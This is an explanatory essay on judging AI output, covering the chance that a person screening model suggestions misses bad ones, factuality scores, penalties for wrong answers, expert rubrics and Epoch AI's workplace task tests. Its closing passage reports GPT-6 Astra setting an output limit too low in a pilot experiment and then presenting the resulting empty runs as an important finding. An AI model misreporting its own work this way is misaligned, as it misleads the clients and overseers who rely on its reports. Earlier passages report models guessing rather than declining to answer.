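The student may also reject the whole list. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the probability of ending up with a useful suggestion from a list of N:

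(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

where a is the probability that a suggestion is both useful and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted at all. In this example, a is 0.2 and s is 0.2 + 0.8m.

| Miss rate | Useful suggestion, from a list of 10 | Bad suggestion, from a list of 10 | Nothing accepted, from a list of 10 | Useful suggestion, from a list of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 0% | 11% | 99% |
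| 5% | 78% | 16% | 6% | 83% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | under 1% | 50% |

The chance of success cannot exceed a / s, however long the list is. Ten more suggestions barely change that chance for a student who misses a quarter of the bad ones.

Whether the list is worth using also depends on how much harm a bad project does. If a useful project is worth 1 and a bad one does h worth of harm, the student breaks even when h = 0.25 / m, where m is the miss rate. At a miss rate of 5%, a bad project would have to do five times as much harm as a useful one does good to cancel the benefit, while at 25% equal harm is enough.

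### Why longer searches can make things worse

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this trade-off in programming. They generated 200 solutions per task with models of that time and accepted the first one that passed a basic set of tests. A correct solution gained 1 point, and a faulty one that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number to allow was often below ten. For a weak model, it could be zero if a faulty solution lost more points than a correct one gained.

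In the school project example, extra suggestions never lower the chance of success, because every suggestion is equally likely to be useful. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so a long run of rejections is evidence that good answers to this request are rare and that the next one to pass is more likely to be a mistake. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this effect for mathematical problems. If only one suggestion in fifty is useful and the miss rate is still 5%, then 71% of accepted suggestions are bad. Someone who rejects twenty-nine ideas and likes the thirtieth therefore has good reason to check it again.

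A model's suggestions may not be independent. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Based on its record on each problem, it would solve 61% of them at least once in ten tries, compared with 96% if all the problems were equally hard. The figure is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Checkers can also make the same mistakes as each other. On a similar set of problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges, so asking for another opinion often repeated the mistake.

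These problems all had correct answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller for project ideas, though Terwiesch and colleagues found that project ideas also resemble one another. The miss rates in the example are invented, and only experiments with people can measure real ones.

### Who gains from delegating?

A person's miss rate depends partly on how hard they try. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses both whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. The worker picks a probability d of delegating and a level of checking effort s, each between 0 and 1. Checking catches an error with probability

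φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs)

where α measures the worker's skill at checking. A worker with an α of 3 catches 95% of errors at full effort and 78% at half effort. With an α of 1, the figures are 63% and 39%. The miss rate is e^(−αs), so reducing it from 25% to 5% takes a little more than twice the effort.

A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand. If the worker succeeds with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a, the overall probability of success is

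(1 − d) · p_w + d · p_a + d · (1 − p_a) · φ(s) · p_w

A task can succeed because the worker does it correctly by hand, the AI gets it right, or the worker catches the AI's error and redoes the work. The worker weighs success against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the task. The employer does too, but cares more about success and less about the worker's effort.

Huang and colleagues prove that a worker's best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing. The worker does the task by hand, delegates it and checks the answer, or delegates it without checking. A tiny difference in skill can change which of these a worker chooses.

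The paper's main illustration shows how a worker can gain from delegating a task to an AI without checking its answer while the employer loses. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer, who gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. If the task takes 2 units of effort, delegating without checking saves the worker those 2 units but loses 1.4 through extra failures, a net gain of 0.6. The employer gains 0.6 from the saved effort but loses 2.6 through the failures, a net loss of 2.

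The illustration uses a slightly different detection curve, 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), and subtracts s units for checking. A worker with an α of 0.1 gains too little from checking to do it, so the employer ends up 2 units worse off. A worker with an α of 1 checks enough to catch 59% of the AI's errors. This raises the success rate to 80%, and the employer gains about 1.7 units.

Good checkers gain the most from delegating to an AI, and some who were too slow by hand to meet the employer's standard can now meet it. Weak checkers may fall below the standard when they delegate, even if they used to work quickly and well by hand. Their choice is still reasonable from their own point of view, since delegating leaves them better off by their own measure. A more accurate AI can make their results worse if it leads them to stop working by hand. A small improvement in checking skill can have the same effect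 if it leads someone to delegate before they can check well enough.

Huang and colleagues derive these results from assumptions and do not present them as findings about actual workplaces. They also show how to fit the model to data, using a study of chest X-rays. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With AI help, the clinician did so in 15, and the AI alone did so in 14. The help reduced the time per case by about a third. From these figures, they estimate that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors and would do better to work without it. A difference of two cases is too small to show whether that is true, even for this clinician.

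The model also only partly fits ill-defined tasks. Huang and colleagues find the same overall pattern in a version where workers repair a faulty result instead of starting again. But the worker still has to recognise a fault, and two people may disagree about whether a plan has one.

### Passing the checking on to others

Someone who uses a model can also leave the checking to somebody else. Lefkowitz argues in *Adversarial Communication* that checking often takes as much effort as doing the work, so using a model mainly benefits people who can pass the checking on. A programmer might generate a feature too large for a colleague to review properly, then get promoted if it succeeds while the reviewer is blamed if it fails. Similarly, students who submit generated essays leave the checking to their teachers, and people who posted ChatGPT's answers on Stack Overflow left it to the site's experts.

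The argument is strongest where people get credit for the volume of work they produce. It is weaker for someone who wants ideas for their own use, because they have to check the ideas themselves.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will be increasingly tempted to skip checks. In its model, the cost of producing work with AI falls much faster than the cost of having people check it. In Lefkowitz's ratio, W, I and E shrink while C stays large, so skipping the check becomes the easiest way to save more time.

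### An answer that was hard to find and quick to check

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an extreme case of an answer that takes almost no effort to check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's Fable 5 model and announced it on social media in July 2026, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a set of numbers into another set of the same size using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In particular, no two inputs can then give the same output. The counterexample turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

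(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The mathematician Terence Tao describes how to check the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). A brief calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. The first input takes only a moment to check, because x and y are both 0 and every term containing either one disappears.

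Finding the map was much harder. For a map of this size, the determinant could contain 1,329 terms that vary with the input, and all of them have to cancel. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thought it very unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force. Computer-checked proofs appeared on the day of the announcement. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents another, independent proof dated the following day.

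In a search like this, the miss rate is practically zero, so failed attempts mislead nobody. But the quick check didn't explain why the map works. Tao wrote that in this form it looks like a "massive miracle", and he used the rest of a long post to make sense of it. His explanation starts with a typical cubic polynomial, which is a product of three linear factors. It can be split into one linear factor and a quadratic in three ways, and these give the three inputs with the same output.

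Ill-defined tasks are rarely this easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check and therefore easy to train AI on. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions from better to worse. The Jacobian counterexample has all of these except the last. A plan for a community garden has hardly any of them, since the neighbours may disagree about what the garden is for and will need at least one growing season to see how the plan turns out. Wei's example of a hard check is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes years to test even though it can be suggested in a moment.

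Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics problem. The neighbours could write down their budget, the size of the plot and the position of the nearest tap before they ask a model for plans. They could then reject some plans quickly, though they couldn't use the list to check whether enough people will keep volunteering after the first summer.

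## How can one answer's useful and false parts be scored together?

The 2022 reading list scored two out of four when each book counted as one item, even though all the authors it named were worth looking up. Scoring smaller units gives credit for those authors. If each entry makes two claims, that the book exists and that its author works on the topic, the list makes eight claims, and six are true. Researchers have built several scores on this idea. The scores differ in how much credit they give for covering more material and how much they deduct for a false statement.

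### Counting the claims that a source supports

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned the idea into a procedure for marking long answers. A person or a program splits an answer into "atomic facts", which are short statements that each contain one piece of information, and looks up each one in a source chosen in advance. The score for an answer is

claims that the source supports / all claims in the answer

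and a model's score is the average over all the answers it gives. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

Min and colleagues asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people, because most statements about a person's life can be checked. They paid freelancers to compare the claims with Wikipedia. Of the three systems, only PerplexityAI could search the web.

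| System (2023) | Biographies it declined to write | Claims per biography | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 9.3% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

These systems are long out of date, but two patterns matter for anyone who asks a model for an overview. ChatGPT scored 80% on the people its training text mentioned most and 16% on those it mentioned least, which fits Fisher's explanation of why models are more reliable on common facts. All three systems were also less accurate near the end of a biography than near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that well-known facts tend to come first and that early errors lead to later ones.

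*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the score, restates its three assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. The second is the hardest to accept outside biographies. In a plan for a camping trip, a wrong opening date for the campsite does more damage than a wrong founding date.

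An unsupported claim may also be true. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, seven were errors that could be found only by reading a whole Wikipedia page, often because the page left out something it should have included if it were true. Five were matters of opinion, and in three cases the freelancers had made a mistake. The freelancers also marked some claims as irrelevant, and these count in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as false claims do. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%.

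Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, whose estimates of a model's score were within two percentage points of the human result. Automatic checks have since become very fast. In *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, Gong and Chen (2026) used a small model to compare 2,015 reports by coding assistants with the evidence supplied, such as a log of which tests had failed, in just over a minute on one processor. The model missed 22% of the reports that contained an unsupported claim and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. Any score that relies on an automatic checker will therefore include the checker's errors.

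### Giving credit for coverage

A biography that contains a single safe claim gets a perfect FActScore. F1@K, a measure from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), corrects this by also asking how close an answer comes to a target of K supported facts. If an answer has S supported facts and N unsupported ones, then

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

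F1@K = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The last line is a kind of average that stays low if either part is low. An answer with no supported facts scores 0.

A request for facts about a town might get two answers. Answer A is short and mostly right, while answer B is three times as long and contains both more useful facts and more false claims.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
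| Supported facts | 8 | 18 |
| False facts | 2 | 12 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Recall if K = 20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| F1@K if K = 20 | 0.53 | **0.72** |
| Recall if K = 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1@K if K = 8 | **0.89** | 0.75 |

Answer A scores higher if the target, K, is 8 facts, and answer B scores higher if it is 20. The ranking changes between K = 11 and K = 12. The right K can't be determined from the answers, because it depends on how much the user wants to know. Someone visiting the town for an afternoon may want eight facts, while someone writing a guidebook may want far more than twenty. An evaluator could set K to the length of a typical answer, but K would then reflect only how much models tend to write.

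K also determines how doubtful a statement can be and still be worth including. As long as an answer has fewer than K supported facts, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (S + N + K)

Each additional statement adds 1 to the denominator whether it is true or false, and adds 2 to the numerator only if it is true. Adding a statement therefore raises the expected score if its probability of being true is more than half the current score. For answer A at K = 20, any statement with more than a 27% chance of being true is worth adding. At K = 8, answer A has already reached the target, so another statement helps only if it is more than 80% likely to be true.

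A model trained to maximise F1@K with a large K would therefore learn to include many statements that are probably false.

### A 2024 experiment with longer critiques

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) varied the length of a model's answers to see how the useful and false parts changed. The model, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find mistakes in short computer programs.

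McAleese and colleagues begin by imagining two critiques of the same faulty program. One describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other raises two quibbles and makes no false claims. The first is arguably more useful, but scoring by the share of supported claims would give it 50% and the second 100%.

One of CriticGPT's actual critiques was similarly mixed. A program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked this by looking at how the file's path began. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, which is a real security hole. It also objected that the program opened files only for reading, and it overstated how serious its other objections were.

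To control the length, the researchers had CriticGPT write critiques in rounds. In each round it had to quote a passage of the program and comment on it, and a second model, trained to predict human ratings, picked out the best versions to continue. This produced 28 candidate critiques for each program. The search then chose the candidate with the highest value of

r + λ · n

where r is the predicted human rating, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a bonus for each comment. The researchers tried four values of λ, which led to critiques with about two, three, four and five comments on average. They didn't need to retrain the model.

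McAleese and colleagues tested these settings on programs in which a human reviewer had already found a bug. With a larger bonus, critiques were less likely to leave out a serious problem and more likely to contain an invented bug or a nitpick. They present this trade-off as a curve. Their reviewers judged only whether each critique contained at least one invented problem, not how many it contained, so the study doesn't show how many invented bugs accompany each additional real one. Reviewers agreed less about whether a critique contained nitpicks or was comprehensive than about whether it mentioned a particular bug they had been told about, so both axes of the curve are less certain than a count of known bugs would be.

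McAleese and colleagues did not know which point on the curve was best, but they found that a person could improve on all of them. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted some of the comments. The edited critiques caught about as many bugs as the model's own and contained fewer invented ones, though still more than critiques people wrote without the model. The contractors typically spent around fifty minutes on each program, so a user who spends two minutes on a critique can't expect the same result.

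### When should a model decline to answer?

FActScore and F1@K mark what a model writes. A model can also decline, and Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that makes this worthwhile when the model is unsure. The evaluator picks a threshold t between 0 and 1 and gives

- 1 point for a correct answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- −t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

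p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

Answering is better than declining when this is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the term pt cancels from both sides, which leaves p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds t. A threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1 point, 0.75 makes it 3 and 0.9 makes it 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the middle case, but their formula gives 3.)

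Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case where t is 0. A wrong answer loses no points, so any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing earns about 0.003 points on average under ordinary grading, but loses 0.99 points on average if a wrong answer is penalized by 1 point.

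The penalty for wrong answers can reverse two models' ranking on a test if one guesses and the other doesn't. Suppose each model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first model declines to answer the 40 it doesn't know and scores 60 under any penalty. The second guesses and, with average luck, gets 70 right and 30 wrong. It scores 70 with no penalty, 40 with a 1-point penalty per error, and −20 with a 3-point penalty.

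Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the other, WildBench, a language model marks answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a false statement. A separate test for hallucination changes little if developers mainly compete on the other tests. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the penalties added to established tests, including SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software.

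They also want each question to state its threshold, as some school exams state their penalty for wrong answers. Without a stated threshold, no model can be best in general unless it is always right, because the best level of caution depends on how much harm errors do. With one, the same model can adjust its caution to each question. It can also answer less specifically. A model that is unsure of the exact date but confident about the season could write "sometime in autumn", which may be all the user needs.

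Like K, the threshold depends on the user. If a wrong answer does h times as much harm as a right one does good, the matching threshold is h / (1 + h). In a published bibliography, an invented title might do nine times as much harm as a real one does good, so the model should be 90% sure a title is real before including it. In a private list of things to search for, the harm might be only a tenth of the benefit, so a title with a 10% chance of being real would be worth listing.

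### How current models do when false answers cost points

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test with a penalty of 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. It consists of 6,000 difficult questions with short answers, in areas such as law, health and software engineering. One asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong. The models can't search the web, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The main score is

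100 · (correct − wrong) / all questions

so declined and partly correct answers count as 0. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which has a narrower meaning than the name suggests:

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

This is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0. A program that declined every question would have come fourth, a limitation Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Grok 4 and GPT-5 gave the most correct answers, 39% each, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, so the score implies that it answered about 31% incorrectly.

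Models have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, according to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting scores 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The difference between these figures implies that it gives false answers to about 12% and declines the remaining 9% or gets them partly right.

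The same figures imply a hallucination rate of more than half for Fable 5.2, compared with just under half for Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier, even though Fable 5.2 gives far fewer false answers. This is because it misses few questions, but guessed on most of those.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Neither is among the top three on the main score, so each can have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, and must have declined or only partly answered nearly all the rest. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, comes next with 8%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that, among models with public weights, larger ones generally answer more of these questions correctly. A small model can thus have a low hallucination rate mainly because it declines often, and someone who relied on it for facts would often get no answer.

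Which model is best depends on how much harm an error does. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the older set of questions. The newer model attempted 93.4% of the questions and got more of them right, but it also gave more false answers. The figures below are calculated from Artificial Analysis's published accuracy and hallucination rates, and the last row applies a higher penalty to the same answers.

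| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| False | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Declined or partly correct | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| Score with no penalty | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Fable 5.1 is better if errors aren't penalized, the two models tie under the test's own penalty, and Fable 5 is better if the penalty is higher. Both would probably have declined more often had they known about the higher penalty, so the last row shows how well the same answers would suit a more cautious user and doesn't predict how the models would behave for one. Claude Opus 5 changed in the same direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that it scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%.

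These results don't show how much of an ordinary answer is false, because Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer and that were difficult for leading models. They also removed ambiguous questions, which is sensible for a test of knowledge but excludes most of what makes a task ill-defined.

### Suggestions with nothing to look up

Suppose the neighbours planning a community garden ask a model for advice. The model suggests putting the compost bins by the gate, so that people can drop off kitchen scraps on the way to work. It correctly states that tomatoes need plenty of sun. It also cites a council rule about compost bins that doesn't exist.

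The neighbours already knew about tomatoes and will use only the suggestion about the position of the bins, which no source can support or contradict. If a marker follows the FActScore procedure and labels the suggestion unsupported or irrelevant, the reply scores one out of three. If the marker leaves the suggestion out, the reply scores one out of two, the same as it would have scored without it. A reply that contained only familiar facts about tomatoes would get full marks. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly to avoid statements that can't be checked against a source.

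Penalties for wrong answers have the same problem, because a suggestion has no probability of being correct until somebody decides what counts as success. If success means that the neighbours find the idea worth discussing, the threshold for offering it should be low. If having to reject a bad idea does them a twentieth as much harm as a good idea does them good, the model should offer any idea with a better than 5% chance of success. The threshold for stating a council rule should be much higher, because a false one could do far more harm. A good reply would therefore apply different thresholds to ideas and facts, but the rule of Kalai and colleagues sets a single threshold for each question.

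An evaluator could score facts and ideas separately, checking the facts against sources and having people judge the ideas, perhaps with criteria written by experts. This works for the compost bins, because the idea is just as good without the invented rule. It works less well when an idea depends on a fact. Advice to apply for a council composting grant before March is worthless if the grant doesn't exist, however sensible the advice sounds. A false statement can also occasionally be useful, for instance if the neighbours look for the invented grant and find a real one.

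## Can expert checklists stand in for a right answer?

An experienced gardener could list what a good plan for the neighbours' community garden should include and avoid, even though there is no single correct plan. Such a list is a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for grading an open-ended answer, usually with points attached. Unlike a count of supported claims, a rubric can give credit for good ideas that no source mentions, as long as its author thought of what matters.

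### Writing and applying a rubric

The gardener first turns general aims into yes-or-no criteria. "Gives good advice about soil" leaves the grader to decide what good advice is, whereas "recommends testing the soil before growing food" does not. The gardener then gives each criterion points according to its importance, with negative points for harmful or false content. A grader decides which criteria apply to the answer. The grader can be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that grades the output of language models. The score is

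points for all the criteria that apply / all the positive points available

The following rubric and its points are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Points | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends testing the soil before growing food | +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Puts the beds where they get sun most of the day | +6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Arranges watering for the summer holidays | +4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
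| Cites a council rule that doesn't exist | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends building vegetable beds from old railway sleepers soaked in creosote | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| **Score** | | **75%** | **50%** | **50%** |

Plan A scores highest despite the invented rule, because it earns 10 points for the soil test and loses only 5 for the invention. Plans B and C tie, although plan B only leaves out a precaution and plan C could put a toxic wood preservative next to the vegetables. If the gardener thinks no amount of good advice makes up for that risk, the rubric needs a separate rule that fails any such plan.

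The negative criteria penalize only the faults that the gardener foresaw. A plan with a made-up frost date loses no points if no criterion covers it. The gardener could add a criterion for "any other false statement", but the grader would then have to check every fact in the plan, which the short checklist was meant to avoid.

Some rubrics make one criterion depend on another. Zhou and Shbita give an example from ComplexBench, a test of how well models follow complicated instructions. The task is to discuss four classic Chinese novels, and the rubric has six questions. The first is whether the model recognised the topic, and the other five depend on the answer. A program can check only one of the six, whether the reply has at least 500 characters. A model judge decides the rest, including whether everything in the reply is accurate. The instructions also tell the model to write "I am still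 learning about this question" if someone asks about other kinds of books. A model that writes this about the novels fails, but its score doesn't show whether it misunderstood the instructions or knew too little about the novels.

### From experts' tasks to experts' criteria

In *DOLOMITES*, an early attempt to test models on experts' open-ended work, Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) recruited 266 people from 25 fields, all with formal education in their field and at least three years' experience. Each described two writing tasks from their job as if teaching a beginner. Filtering left 519 tasks, such as planning a lesson, drafting a legal opinion and writing a procedure for testing whether a substance is toxic.

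Other experts who then rated the tasks thought that people in their field were likely to do about 76% of them regularly, and that about 61% would take between an hour and a week. For about 62%, they would find it useful to have an AI system write a first draft for an expert to check and improve. These ratings show that experts wanted such drafts in 2024, but not whether the drafts would have saved them time.

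To turn the tasks into a test, Malaviya and colleagues had a model write examples based on web documents. The experts who had contributed the tasks then corrected the examples, producing a set of 1,857. Each example contains one answer that an expert approved, but another good answer, such as a different lesson plan, might have little in common with it. Malaviya and colleagues acknowledge that the usual automatic measures are not designed to capture expert knowledge.

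*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses criteria instead of a single approved answer. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, some with members of the public and some with health professionals, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. For the replies, 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, wrote 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and *HealthBench* calculates a reply's score in the same way as for the garden plans.

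GPT-4.1, the model judge, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. Arora and colleagues compared its decisions with those of physicians on 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were especially important. They measured performance with macro F1, which averages how well a grader recognises replies that meet a criterion and how well it recognises those that don't, so a grader that always said yes would do badly. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 out of 1, and it did better than the average physician in five of the test's seven themes.

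This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can apply those 34 criteria about as reliably as a physician. The comparison did not cover the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. It also did not test whether the criteria were the right ones. A study of patients would be needed to find out whether people who receive high-scoring replies make better health decisions.

When the test came out, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32% and o3 60%. On HealthBench Hard, a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations, the best score was 32%. GPT-5 raised it to 46% in August 2025. OpenAI developed the test, the judge and all of these models.

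### What a row of As can score

Some tests, such as the popular instruction-following test IFEval, avoid the need for a judge by including only criteria that a program can check. One IFEval prompt requests a story from a man's perspective that includes some conversation and uses the letter "i" no more than twice. The program checks only the number of times "i" appears, so a reply consisting of a single letter would pass.

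Zhou and Shbita tested a baseline that writes the same string of letters, such as "AAA", whatever the request. It scored 17.55, compared with 19.72 for GPT-2. The baseline scored mainly by satisfying rules about length, letters and keywords.

A low score on IFEval is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow instructions at all. A high score is stronger evidence, because a row of As can't score 80. A model that scores 80 must be following many of the instructions, though its stories may still be very bad.

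Rubrics written by experts can have a similar weakness. A general gardening leaflet that mentions sunlight and summer watering would score 50% on the garden rubric, the same as plan B, despite containing nothing about the neighbours' plot. Evaluators can check how high a generic answer scores by grading one before they grade any models.

Using a judge adds another kind of error. Zhou and Shbita report that ComplexBench scores varied by up to 2% when the same judge graded the same outputs with different random seeds. Scores also changed by 2% to 4% between the English and Chinese versions of the test. A difference of one or two points between models may therefore be noise. Repeated grading reveals random variation, but not a bias that the judge shows every time, such as favouring its own style of writing.

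### One score rises and the total falls

Zhou and Shbita's other case study concerns diagrams written in Mermaid, a notation that lets people draw diagrams by writing text. A sequence diagram shows which part of a system sends which message, and in what order. In one task, the model had to draw a sequence diagram of what happens when someone uploads a document through a mobile app, including what the app does if the file is too large. The model's diagram had inconsistent markers for when each part was active and handled errors incorrectly.

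Many different diagrams could be acceptable, so two model judges graded each one on several criteria, including syntax, logic, completeness and the tracking of errors. The combined score averaged the two judges' grades and weighted every criterion equally. Zhou and Shbita then changed the prompts, mainly by adding worked examples. The logic scores of two small models rose, from 67.71 to 80.58 for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and from 58.90 to 73.90 for Granite 3.3-8B-Instruct, but the combined score fell.

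The criteria had equal weight, so Llama's other scores must have dropped by more than 12.87 points in total to outweigh the improvement in logic. Zhou and Shbita suggest that the new diagrams may have been less complete. Someone who wanted to understand the order of events might still have preferred them, but someone planning to build software from them might not have.

Zhou and Shbita recommend that evaluators state what a test measures and what it leaves out, vary the wording and order of instructions as real users would, and report separate scores for different qualities and kinds of failure. They advise using programs for anything that can be checked mechanically, such as whether Mermaid can read a diagram's code, and a judge only for the rest. They also recommend publishing the judge's exact instructions and settings, how often judges agree, and the uncertainty in the final scores.

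The diagrams support the case for separate scores, because the combined score alone would have hidden a large improvement in logic. However, this evidence comes from two small models and ratings from two model judges, and Zhou and Shbita do not publish the combined scores. The row of As is a good reason to state what a test leaves out. Zhou and Shbita rely mainly on other researchers' results to support varying the wording, and they don't test whether their advice helps anyone choose a more useful model.

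The tasks in both case studies are also fairly well defined compared with a request for project ideas. Diagram code has a grammar, and the instructions in IFEval state exactly what the program will check. Separate scores would probably still help with vaguer tasks, since users could weight each quality to suit their needs. But somebody would first have to decide which qualities to score.

### Most of the criteria met, but no task passed

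A rubric gives partial credit, but an employer or client often has to decide whether to accept the work or send it back. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has shown this difference by testing models on its own work. As Mantell and Stewart describe in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in its October 2026 round, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning research. Each model received about the same information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

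Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. The researchers consider a task fit to hand over to a model only if the model meets every criterion.

The difference between partial credit and acceptance was even larger in the next round, which Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, yet none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index did not predict the 17-point difference.

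Both results can be true because a model fails a task if it misses even one criterion. Suppose every task has 20 criteria and a model has the same chance of meeting each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

At 82%, the model would have about a four-in-five chance of failing all 11 such tasks. The table also shows why acceptance rates can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Real criteria aren't independent, though. Hong and colleagues suspect that models may earn many of their points on the easier criteria. If every task has one hard criterion that a model always misses, the model will fail every task however high its average score.

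The pass rate also depends on which tasks are included. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models can do lowers the pass rate.

A single attempt at each of 11 tasks is also a small sample. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models. Participants warned that a single output can be misleading, and they often looked at five to ten outputs for the same request. Repeated attempts might therefore change Epoch's averages, and might even produce an acceptable result.

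### Which score does a user need?

Someone who wants to pass a report to a client without reading it needs to know how often a model's work is acceptable as it stands. Meeting 82% of the criteria is not enough if the other 18% includes a serious mistake. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled a client who trusted the report.

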